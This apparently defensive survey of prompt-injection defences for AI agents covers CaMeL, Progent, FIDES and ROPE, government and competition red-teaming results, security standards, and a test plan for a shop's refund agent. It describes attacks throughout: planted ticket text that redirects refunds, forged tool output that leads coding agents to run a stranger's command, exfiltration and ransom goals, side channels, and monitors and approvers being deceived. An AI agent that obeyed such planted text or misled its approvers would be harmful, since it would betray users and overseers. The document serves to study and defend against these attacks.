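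The interpreter has blocked a payment to the attacker's account. It would also block a refund to an honest customer who had changed banks, because that account number would also come from a ticket. To make the refund, the employee would have to check the new account and type its number into the request.

The policy can be written as a rule about sets. Let src(v) be the set of places that a value v came from. When a program computes v from two other values, a and b,

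src(v) = src(a) ∪ src(b)

and the shop allows a refund to account d only if

src(d) ⊆ {employee's request, order database}

Suppose the employee asks for the refund to go to the card used for the purchase. The card number comes from the order database, but it is looked up using an order number from the ticket. If the card number inherits the ticket's tag, the policy blocks even the legitimate £40 refund. If it doesn't, text planted in the ticket can still make the shop refund another customer's order to that customer's card. The attacker gains nothing, but the shop has still issued a refund it didn't intend. The shop could prevent this by also requiring that the order belong to the customer account that filed the ticket, which the ticket system records separately from the ticket's text.

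### Why misleading the quarantined model is not enough

An attacker who completely controls CaMeL's quarantined model controls only the contents of some variables, whereas misleading the model in an ordinary agent gives the attacker control of its next tool call. The attacker can't add a call to CaMeL's program because the planning model finished it before the interpreter fetched the ticket. The attacker also can't remove the tags, because the interpreter attaches them without input from either model.

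*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof, for a small example, that privacy tags stop an injection from leaking data. An agent has access to private notes and replies to an email. An injection makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its answer, and without tags the program sends them out. With tags, an answer counts as private if any of the model's inputs was private, so the interpreter refuses to send it. The proof covers every possible behaviour of the quarantined model, so a more persuasive injection can't change the result.

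Separating the two models protects the list of calls, but the tags are also needed to protect the values in those calls. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the planning model's program fixes the subject and body of an email, while the quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from untrusted text. An injection can't alter the subject or body. It could change the address, but the address stays tagged as untrusted, so a policy can reject it.

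### Three ideas from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues relate these designs to older work on computer security. In 1972, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a system against a policy. Programs must be unable to bypass or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. CaMeL's interpreter can serve as a reference monitor for tool calls. If the developer also gives the agent a shell that the interpreter doesn't control, an attacker may be able to use the shell to bypass the interpreter.

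In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Giving an agent a database role that can change only a ticket's priority applies this principle to the agent's whole job. A system-level defence can apply it to a single request, so that an agent with general permission to issue refunds can issue only the one the employee has asked for.

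Kenneth Biba's integrity model, published in 1977, ranks programs and data by how much they can be trusted. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data, and a program may not write to anything above its own level. Under this model, the refund agent could no longer issue refunds once it had read a ticket, which is also the effect of the rule that David C repeated.

CaMeL avoids this difficulty by splitting the work between two models. The planning model never reads the ticket, so it keeps the employee's level of trust. The quarantined model reads the ticket and drops to the customer's level, but it has no tools to misuse. Values from the ticket keep the customer's level when they are passed to the refund call, and CaMeL applies its policy to determine whether the call can use them.

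CaMeL's "capabilities" are tags that record a value's sources and permitted readers, and a separate policy determines what anyone may do with the value. These tags are different from the tokens that Hardy proposed for the compiler at Tymshare.

### How Progent, FIDES and ROPE differ

Three other systems also check calls outside the model, but they check different things and get their policies from different places.

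| System | What it checks before a call | Who writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The sources and permitted readers of the arguments | Developers |
| Progent | The tool's name and the values of its arguments | A language model, within any fixed rules that people add |
| FIDES | Labels for trust and secrecy | Whoever configures the agent |
| ROPE | Whether each sensitive value appears in an accepted source | People review a table of defaults, and a language model adjusts it for each request |

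*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and adds a list of rules. One rule might allow a refund only for order 512 and only up to £100. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the list from the user's request before the agent has read any outside text. A company can also add fixed rules that the model's list can't override, which would suit the shop's £100 limit.

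An agent often discovers what it needs as it works. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. Only after reading the email does the agent learn that it must summarise other emails and post the summary on Slack. The language model can therefore propose a new list of rules after the agent reads something. Let A(P) be the set of calls that list P permits, and P′ the proposed replacement. If

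A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

the new list permits nothing that the old one didn't, so Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. A program called a solver makes this comparison by logic, so an injection that misleads the language model can't disguise a wider list as a narrower one.

Progent doesn't track where values come from. If its rules allow refunds to any account, a refund to the attacker's account will pass. A rule that names the correct account will stop the attack, but the language model has to write that rule, and it may have to get the account number from data the agent has read.

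*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data by how trusted and how secret it is. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on every source. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

FIDES also labels the conversation. If the main model reads an untrusted ticket, the conversation becomes untrusted, and a policy can forbid refunds from then on. To avoid this, FIDES can store the ticket in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the ticket. If the main model needs information from the ticket, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, so an attacker can pass little to the main model. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the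 main model can choose its next call after each result.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on checks that other software already makes, such as a mail system's verification of a sender. A table lists every tool that changes something and every argument through which an attacker could do harm. Each argument has a default rule about where its value may come from. For each task, a language model called the router can adjust these rules, but it reads only trusted material, chiefly the user's request and the table.

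When the agent requests a call, ROPE looks for each guarded value in the accepted sources. Depending on the rule, these can include the user's request, messages from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and the user's protected records. The complete value has to match, so "bank.com" doesn't pass just because "mybank.com" appears in the request.

ROPE doesn't check how the agent chose the value. Suppose the shop's rule accepts any card in its order records, and the agent has read both a stranger's order and one of the attacker's own. Planted text could then cause the agent to refund the stranger's order to the attacker's card, and the rule would allow it. In CaMeL, the program would take the card from the same order as the price, which prevents this substitution. ROPE lets the agent adapt more freely than CaMeL does, but it also lets an attacker choose among the accepted values.

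### The exact guarantees

| System | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add calls to the program, and no call runs if its tags break the policy | The request is trustworthy, the tags are correct and survive every step, and the policy covers the harm |
| Progent | The set of permitted calls can't grow without approval | The initial rules are sound, every call passes through the check, and the approver refuses harmful additions |
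| FIDES | No call runs if its labels break the policy | Every source has the right labels, and the policy covers the harm |
| ROPE | A value found only in text that an attacker could write can't fill an argument guarded by a rule about its origin | Identity checks are truthful, protected records stay clean, and the table lists every harmful argument |

Checks that rely on stored records can fail if an attacker can get those records changed. If the refund agent can also update customers' bank details, a planted ticket could make it save the attacker's account in a customer's record. A later refund to the account on record would then pass every check. Ma and colleagues prevent this by requiring each change to a protected field to meet a rule at least as strict as the rules for any later call that uses that field.

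None of the four systems guarantees that the agent will do what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their tests. In 23, the agent's answer recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let the agent take a sensitive value entirely from text that an attacker could write. ROPE worked as specified in all 51 cases, because its guarantee didn't cover these harms.

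### What the developers measured

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

CaMeL has done much worse elsewhere than this seemingly modest loss of seven percentage points. It completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn when Ma and colleagues compared it with ROPE. One likely reason is that CaMeL's planning model has to write a working program before it has seen any of the data. This is hard for a weak model, and for any model when the next step depends on the data. The 77% figure therefore applies to a capable model working on fairly predictable tasks.

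Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when they gave it suitable policies. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against both FIDES and the simpler designs, so hiding text in variables was not enough without rules about tool calls. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Using only the initial rules, written from the user's request, reduced it to 2.5%. In the 1.0% test, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the rules. Progent's guarantee applies only between approvals, so it gave no protection against a harmful expansion. The 1.0% depended on the language model proposing sensible rules, which is encouraging about the model but is not evidence that the guarantee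 stopped the attacks.

ROPE limited the attack success rate on AgentDyn to between 0.2% and 0.3% on four models. With ROPE, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 46.7% when undefended. These figures depend on the router, and Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they substituted Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.3% to 5.8% because the router loosened too many rules. When they ignored all of the router's decisions to loosen rules, the rate fell to zero for every router they tried, but with the three cheaper routers the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

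### The independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model in June 2026, and the results differed widely across the three AgentDojo settings they used. They ran Progent in its default configuration, which let the model that writes its rules also widen them, and their adaptive attack tried to exploit this. The utility columns below show the share of user tasks the agent completed while under attack.

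| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In the office setting, the undefended agent never carried out an attack. Narisetty and colleagues checked that the injections had reached the model. In one run, the agent read an injection in a calendar entry but only answered the user's question about the day's appointments. This setting therefore can't show whether Progent prevents attacks, only that it halved the share of tasks the agent completed.

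The zeros also lower all three mean attack rates. With banking and Slack alone, the attack success rate was about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% for the adaptive attack. Progent still cuts the rate about sixfold, but the remaining rate is about one and a half times the 4.2% mean.

In banking, the adaptive attack's success rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than the standard attack's. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the increase as within one standard deviation, but the standard deviations were 0.7 and 1.3 points. Still, the rates correspond to about four successful standard attacks and about eight successful adaptive ones across all three runs, which is too few to show whether adapting the attack helped.

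The three runs gave similar results, but they used the same eight user tasks in each setting, with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible. This shows that the experiment is repeatable, but other tasks might give different results. The researchers left out the travel setting because the small model got stuck in long loops. They also used that model to write Progent's rules, whereas Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o. A better model might have written rules that blocked fewer legitimate calls. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, which would raise costs for a shop that pays per call.

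### Mistakes in the labels

A system that relies on labels is only as reliable as the software that assigns them. Narisetty and colleagues consider label assignment underspecified in every system they surveyed. These systems generally treat whatever the user types as trustworthy, so an attacker can get hostile text past the boundary by persuading an employee to paste it into a request. Narisetty and colleagues also note that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

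Systems with several agents have more boundaries that designers can get wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes injections that start in a database and cross from one agent to another. If a CaMeL agent treats another agent's message as a user's request, its planning model may read the attacker's words, which the design is meant to prevent.

ROPE trusts only sources that the platform has authenticated. It treats a whole file or web page as untrusted unless it can trace the content to a verified identity, even if the user named the file. This removes much of the guesswork but blocks legitimate values along with hostile ones. It also needs the platform to supply reliable records of origin, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge real platforms do unevenly.

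### Attacks that change the facts

Most injections contain instructions for the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that leave the user's task unchanged but falsify the information the agent uses to do it. The attacker writes text that imitates the layout of a tool's output. For example, the mail software correctly stores this text as the body of one email, but the model may read part of it as a separate email from a trusted colleague.

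The researchers used this method against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three coding agents. In one attack, the agents mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a project's maintainer and ran the stranger's command. In another, they accepted a malicious code change because the description made it look as though they had already reviewed a harmless one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

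Choi and colleagues then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on GPT-5.2. Without additional defences, the attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions. The model's resistance to hostile instructions gave it little protection against forged facts.

With two models but no policies, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 25.0% because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values. Policies should have caught those values, but the rate with CaMeL's normal policies was still 23.1%. CaMeL's guarantee requires tags to survive every step, but Choi and colleagues found that the published software lost them when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output. They reported this to CaMeL's developers as a bug.

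CaMeL's strict mode also tracks whether untrusted data influenced a condition in the program, such as whether to issue a refund at all. It stopped all 108 attacks, but utility was 36.5%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Progent kept utility at 81.4% but allowed 22.2% of the attacks, because its rules didn't always restrict the arguments the attackers falsified.

Another defence added random characters to the names of data fields so that an attacker couldn't predict them. This reduced the attack success rate to 28.7%, with utility at 83.3%. It failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list, for example by adding up every transaction, because the agent counted the forged entry even though its field names were wrong.

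ROPE takes a sender's identity from the mail system, not the model's reading of the message, so a forged sender should not affect its labels. Choi and colleagues did not test it, though, and the attack could still mislead the agent about which accepted value to use.

### Leaks through side channels

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it into a message. Suppose a program visits a public web page only if a private document mentions a merger. The page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit, even though no text from the document has left the company. A leak through a system's observable behaviour is called a side channel.

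Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. One used an indirect dependency like the one in the merger example, and the other used errors that an attacker could trigger. Costa and colleagues' formal analysis of tracking labels as an agent runs has a similar limit. It covers direct copying of secrets, but not everything someone could infer from the agent's behaviour.

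A refusal can also leak information. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an attacker who sees a refused call with its arguments may learn about the private notes that influenced those arguments, while seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. A developer should keep the arguments out of any error message that an outsider can read.

Strict tracking of conditions closes some of these leaks but reduces utility, as Choi and colleagues measured. A shop mainly worried about fraudulent refunds might reasonably accept the remaining side channels. A law firm that uses an agent to search confidential files would have more reason to choose stricter tracking.

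### When outside text has to decide

Costa and colleagues give a definition that helps to identify the tasks these systems handle well. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would correctly complete a task when the data is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

Forwarding the latest email to a manager is data independent if the agent can pass the email in a variable. Handling the next support ticket is not, because the agent has to read the ticket to know whether the customer needs a refund or a replacement.

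FIDES can handle some of these tasks by restricting what the quarantined model may report. If the model can only answer "refund", "replacement" or "neither", an attacker can cause the wrong choice but can't supply an account number. This works when the developer can list the options in advance, but not when the necessary value exists only in untrusted text.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an electricity bill that is the only source of the supplier's account number. ROPE refuses the payment even though nobody has attacked the agent, because a forged number would also come from the bill. In tests without attacks, ROPE refused at least one call in 96 of the tasks that failed, and 83 of those refusals had this cause. If the user's past payments included the supplier's account number, ROPE could accept it from there.

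Naming a person in the request can also help. When a user asked the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a code repository, ROPE accepted values from John's authenticated email and the agent completed the task. DRIFT kept the agent to the plan made before it read the email. But ROPE's approach makes the agent's security depend on John's trustworthiness and the security of his mailbox. If somebody steals his password, a message they send from his account will also pass authentication.

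### Asking a person

When software can't decide whether to accept a value, it can ask the user. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL does this when outside text has to drive an important action. The usual objection is that users tire of approving requests, as Supabase warned. Costa and colleagues add that an attacker may deceive the person approving.

Progent requests approval only when an update would expand its rules, which reduces the number of requests. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo experiments, 6% of updates needed approval. That may be tolerable, but the approver still has to recognise harmful updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies rule updates based on hostile tool results as a weakness of Progent, and an approver who accepts every request does not protect against this.

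The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked for approval before running a command, but the explanation on the screen came from the model that the attacker had already misled. It described the command as the maintainer's fix, so approving it would have seemed reasonable. In a separate test, a monitoring model allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, giving the right reason in only one of those 14 cases.

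An approval request should therefore take its facts from the software that tracks provenance, not from the model's description of what it is doing. For the refund agent, the screen could show the refund amount, the destination account and the card used for the purchase, and note that the account number appears only in the ticket. The employee could then phone the customer on the number in the order record before approving the change.

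## Government tests, public competitions and security standards

Most of the figures for CaMeL, Progent, FIDES and ROPE come from the teams that built them, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish failure rates for their own models. Government institutes and the security company Gray Swan have also attacked agents to measure how often attacks succeed. Standards bodies have begun to set out what developers should do before releasing an agent. Their standards mostly call for safeguards and some testing, with little detail on how strong the attacker in those tests has to be.

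### The American hijacking test

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a test of "agent hijacking", NIST's term for indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The NIST centre now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran AgentDojo on Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models of the time.

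They first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding harms it didn't cover. In the new scenarios, a planted instruction told the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often obeyed each kind of instruction.

CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute on attacks aimed at this model. Their red team, the testers who play the attacker, developed the attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on other office tasks set aside for testing. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Because the team tested on fresh tasks, it can't have reached 81% just by tailoring the text to particular requests. The new attacks, though written for office tasks,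 also worked in the bank, Slack and travel settings.

Both measurements were of the same model. Anthropic had made it more resistant to older attacks than its predecessor, but that didn't show how well it would resist skilled attackers who focused on it.

CAISI also repeated its attacks, because a language model can respond differently to identical input. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The rate was still well below 100%, so some attacks were probably much harder than others, as in the later results for Claude Opus 4.5.

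The five goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to a ransom attack, in which the agent would email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand money for their return. An average gives these goals equal weight, so CAISI reported each one separately. The ransom attack rarely succeeded but would have done great damage. The instruction to run a malicious script was dangerous and usually succeeded, which the 57% average did not show. The low rate on the ransom attack may reflect a lack of ability rather than resistance, because the attack required a long series of correct steps. If so, a more capable model might be more dangerous.

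These scores are out of date, since Anthropic has replaced the model several times. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that CAISI later evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. In some cases, testers could more easily trick the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information about securing agents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2026), it mentioned least privilege and the instruction hierarchy as measures that organisations already use, but the notice doesn't require anyone to adopt them.

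### The first competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. The agents ran on 22 models and worked with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted. The competition produced the *Agent Red Teaming* benchmark, which Anthropic later used to test Opus 4.5.

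On average, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, the category closest to unintended operations, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%, a nearly ninefold difference. One plausible explanation is that developers had put more effort into training models to refuse bad requests from users than to distrust instructions in a log file. But participants chose their own methods, and the indirect attacks may have had easier goals, so the competition doesn't show how much of the gap came from putting the text in a document instead of the chat window.

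Across all attacks, an average of 12.7% of user sessions included a success, but only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). The rates differ because one session could contain several attempts.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but its resistance didn't improve in proportion.

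### The competition on indirect injection

Gray Swan followed this with a competition devoted to indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked the action and a language model scored the agent's final reply.

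The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13. Successes against each model continued at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

These rates understate how often attacks affect backend systems, because they exclude attacks that worked but that the agent revealed. A shop loses its £900 in those cases too. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for its reply in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus met the conditions in only 23.7% of such cases, so its published 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

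Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, whereas real attackers usually know less. Most models also ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have made some of them easier to mislead.

The competition's success rate can't be treated as an upper bound. An attack counted as a success only if the participant submitted it for judging, while every attempt counted in the total. The prize pool was $40,000, and better-paid or more persistent attackers might have found more. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers eventually beat every scenario.

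The two competitions don't show whether models improved between them, because the second used different models and scenarios, usually required secrecy, and counted attempts instead of sessions. Model developers helped fund both competitions, and some of their employees co-wrote the second paper. However, participants saw the models under random names, which made it difficult to favour any company.

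Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. These rounds focused on irreversible actions, such as destroying data or sending money. The report also refers to CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

By November 2026, Gray Swan had also organised a three-week bug bounty for attacks on production agents, which include the software that companies put around their models. These agents are closer to what customers use than a model working in a simulated job. Reflection, a co-sponsor, calls the bounty the largest and most realistic exercise of its kind.

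### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition on indirect injection, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. The 2025 competition showed the same general pattern.

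An attacker who wants a text that works widely would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant model available. A few people may be enough to find such a text. A single participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

So testers can learn almost nothing about a resistant model even from a large collection of attacks. Gray Swan published 95 of the attacks, selecting only ones that had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed commercial model, presumably to limit misuse. A company that runs them against one of those commercial models will therefore see few successes, if any, and could mistake this for good security. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to the British and American institutes. Others can ask for an evaluation on the complete benchmark.

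Some attacks that had beaten a model also failed when the researchers tried them again on that same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked the second time. If a developer changes an agent and a previously successful attack then fails once, that is weak evidence that the change helped, because the attack might have failed anyway.

### What the standards ask for

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, is the most formal of the main documents. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it or publish a matching national standard. In ETSI's documents, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

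Developers and operators must ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". They must also give a system permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality", and assess the risk of those permissions. TrendAI's ticket agent would have failed the permissions requirement because it could write to the whole database but needed to change only one column. The refund agent could pass because it needs the payment key to do its job.

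ETSI also requires developers to test systems before release and operators to test them before deployment. It recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers and running a new round of tests for each major update. For an agent, a new tool should count as a major update.

The introduction to ETSI's standard names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but none of the provisions mentions it. One provision recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give operators or end users "unintended influence over the system". The attacker in an indirect injection is usually neither an operator nor an end user, but the standard's broader requirement to withstand attacks would still cover the case.

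The Japan AI Safety Institute's guidance is voluntary. The institute revised its evaluation guide in July 2026 to cover agents, after collecting more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents. *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド 概要* (2026), its summary of the new version, lists questions for developers to ask, including whether an agent can reach only the information and tools it needs, and whether the developer can observe and control high-risk tasks, such as deleting files or gaining extra permissions. The developer has to define those tasks in advance, so a shop that forgot to list refunds could answer yes to the second question and still have no control over them.

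The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) advises testers to decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack and how many times to repeat each one, because an attack that fails in a test may succeed later. It also advises them to keep logs and to attack the whole system, even if the supplier has already tested the model thoroughly. The institute warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails. This guide predates the 2026 revision for agents, and its practical example is a system that retrieves documents to help a model answer questions.

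OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes prompt injection and excessive agency in its Top 10 risks for language-model applications. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agents, according to the software vendor Respan. Developers can use these lists to identify risks, but an auditor would find more to check in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, which its project describes as a catalogue of "testable security requirements".

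LRQA, an assurance firm, says that version 1.0 of AISVS requires human approval for high-impact actions, authorisation checks while the agent runs, and a way to shut the agent down. For agents that use MCP servers, the standard also covers permissions for individual tools and screening tool responses for indirect injection.

AISVS does not cover ordinary software weaknesses such as SQL injection, and OWASP tells organisations to apply its older application standard as well. TrendAI's attack on the read-only database server shows why both standards are necessary, because it combined a prompt injection with a flaw in how the server handled SQL.

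The table classifies the main items and, for each, gives one way a system could satisfy it and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

| Source | What it asks for | Type | How a compliant system could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Only the permissions that the system needs | Control | The attacker misuses a necessary permission |
| ETSI | A system that withstands attacks | Result, with no measure | The assessor accepts a test with old attacks |
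| ETSI | Testing before release and before deployment | Test | The testers never revise their attacks |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Observation and control of high-risk tasks | Control | The developer left the harmful task off the list |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | No harmful requests to outside systems and no leaks | Result, with no measure | The evaluation was too short to produce one |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Clear success criteria, repeated attacks and a test of the whole system | Test | The attackers lacked skill or time |
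| LRQA, on OWASP's AISVS | Human approval for high-impact actions | Control | The person approves a misleading description |
| LRQA, on OWASP's AISVS | Screening of tool responses | Control | The attacker rewrites the text until the filter misses it |

### Passing an audit and failing an attack

Two of these failures have already happened in tests. The PIGuard filter would have passed an audit that used only static attacks, but AutoDojo's revised attacks often got past it. Choi and colleagues attacked coding agents that asked a person for approval, as AISVS requires for high-impact actions, but the agents gave that person a misleading explanation.

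Compliance would still have prevented some of the attacks on databases. ETSI's permissions requirement, for example, would have protected TrendAI's customer table even from an attacker who adapted. Requirements to screen text or train staff about AI threats give much weaker assurance, because they work only if someone or something recognises the attack.

ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks could in principle cover everything else. A strict assessor might decide that an agent with an 81% failure rate does not comply. But the standard itself specifies no attacker, number of attempts or acceptable failure rate, though ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216. The standard also states that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after developers apply controls, so a developer could describe the same 81% as remaining risk.

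A numerical pass mark would not solve this on its own. With a limit of 15%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed CAISI's test with the strongest existing attack and failed with the new one. A body that wanted a measured result would also have to specify who attacks, how many times they may try, whether they can adapt, and which harms count. If it used the same attacks for every product, developers could train against them and the result would gradually become less meaningful. Changing the attacks over time would mean that scores from tests a year apart could not be compared. Gray Swan's repeated competitions partly avoid the comparison problem by testing several models in each round.

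CAISI and Gray Swan can also draw on people and money that a small shop doesn't have. The shop could use a published score for the model behind its refund agent, but that score wouldn't cover the shop's payment tool, the agent's permissions or the text customers can submit. The Japanese guide calls for testing the whole system for this reason, and ETSI makes the operator, here the shop, responsible for testing before deployment.

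## A worked test plan for a refund agent

This plan shows how the shop could carry out the testing that ETSI requires. No shop has run it, and the numbers of tickets and attempts are illustrative, but each step follows a practice that researchers have published.

### The claim

The shop wants to test the claim that no text in a ticket, order note or attachment can cause a refund that exceeds the amount paid or goes to an account not on the order.

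Some terms in this claim need definitions before anyone can test it. The accounts "on the order" are the cards or accounts that paid for it, as the payment service recorded them at the time. The customer's current record doesn't count, since a planted ticket could make the agent change it. The "amount paid" has to subtract earlier refunds, or an attacker could get £40 back three times for the same kettle. The claim covers only refunds that the agent makes without staff approval.

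For an order o, let A(o) be the set of accounts that paid, P(o) the amount paid and R(o) the total refunded so far. The agent may refund an amount a to an account d only if

d ∈ A(o), a > 0 and R(o) + a ≤ P(o)

The agent in the original example would fail immediately, because its software forwarded any well-formed call. Suppose the shop has since added an enforcement layer, a small program that checks every refund call against this condition and is the only component that holds the payment key.

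The shop could go further by removing the account from the refund call, so that the software always used the card on record. Half the claim would then hold for the same reason that a parameterised query is safe. In this plan, the account stays in the call because some customers split a payment between a gift card and a bank card, and the agent has to choose between them.

### Step one: send forbidden calls straight to the layer

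The claim covers every possible text, which is too many to test. But under this design, text can cause a refund only through a tool call, and refund calls vary much less than text. The tester therefore writes the calls that a completely hijacked model might make and sends them directly to the enforcement layer, without running the model. If the layer refuses every forbidden call, a ticket can't cause a forbidden refund, however it is worded.

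*Parallax* (2026) calls this method "Assume-Compromise Evaluation" and applies it to an agent system with its own enforcement layer. In its default configuration, the layer blocked 277 of 280 harmful test calls, all of which ran when it was off. The layer sends ambiguous calls to a language model, which had classified the other three as harmless. The shop's layer only compares account numbers and amounts, so the shop can require it to refuse every forbidden call.

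The testers had first tried the attacks through three ordinary models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the models requested a harmful call, whether the layer was on or off, so the testers learned nothing about the layer from these runs.

For the refund agent, the list of forbidden calls might begin like this:

| Forbidden call | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|
| The right order and amount, but an unknown account | The layer doesn't check the account |
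| An account from a different order | The layer accepts any account in the shop's records |
| One penny more than the amount paid | The layer rounds or compares incorrectly |
| Several partial refunds that together exceed the amount paid | The layer ignores earlier refunds |
| Two full refunds at the same moment | The layer checks both before it records either |
| An amount in a different currency or number format | The layer and the payment service interpret the amount differently |
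| A change to the stored account, then a refund to it | The layer trusts a record that the agent can edit |
| A refund through some other tool | Some refunds bypass the layer |

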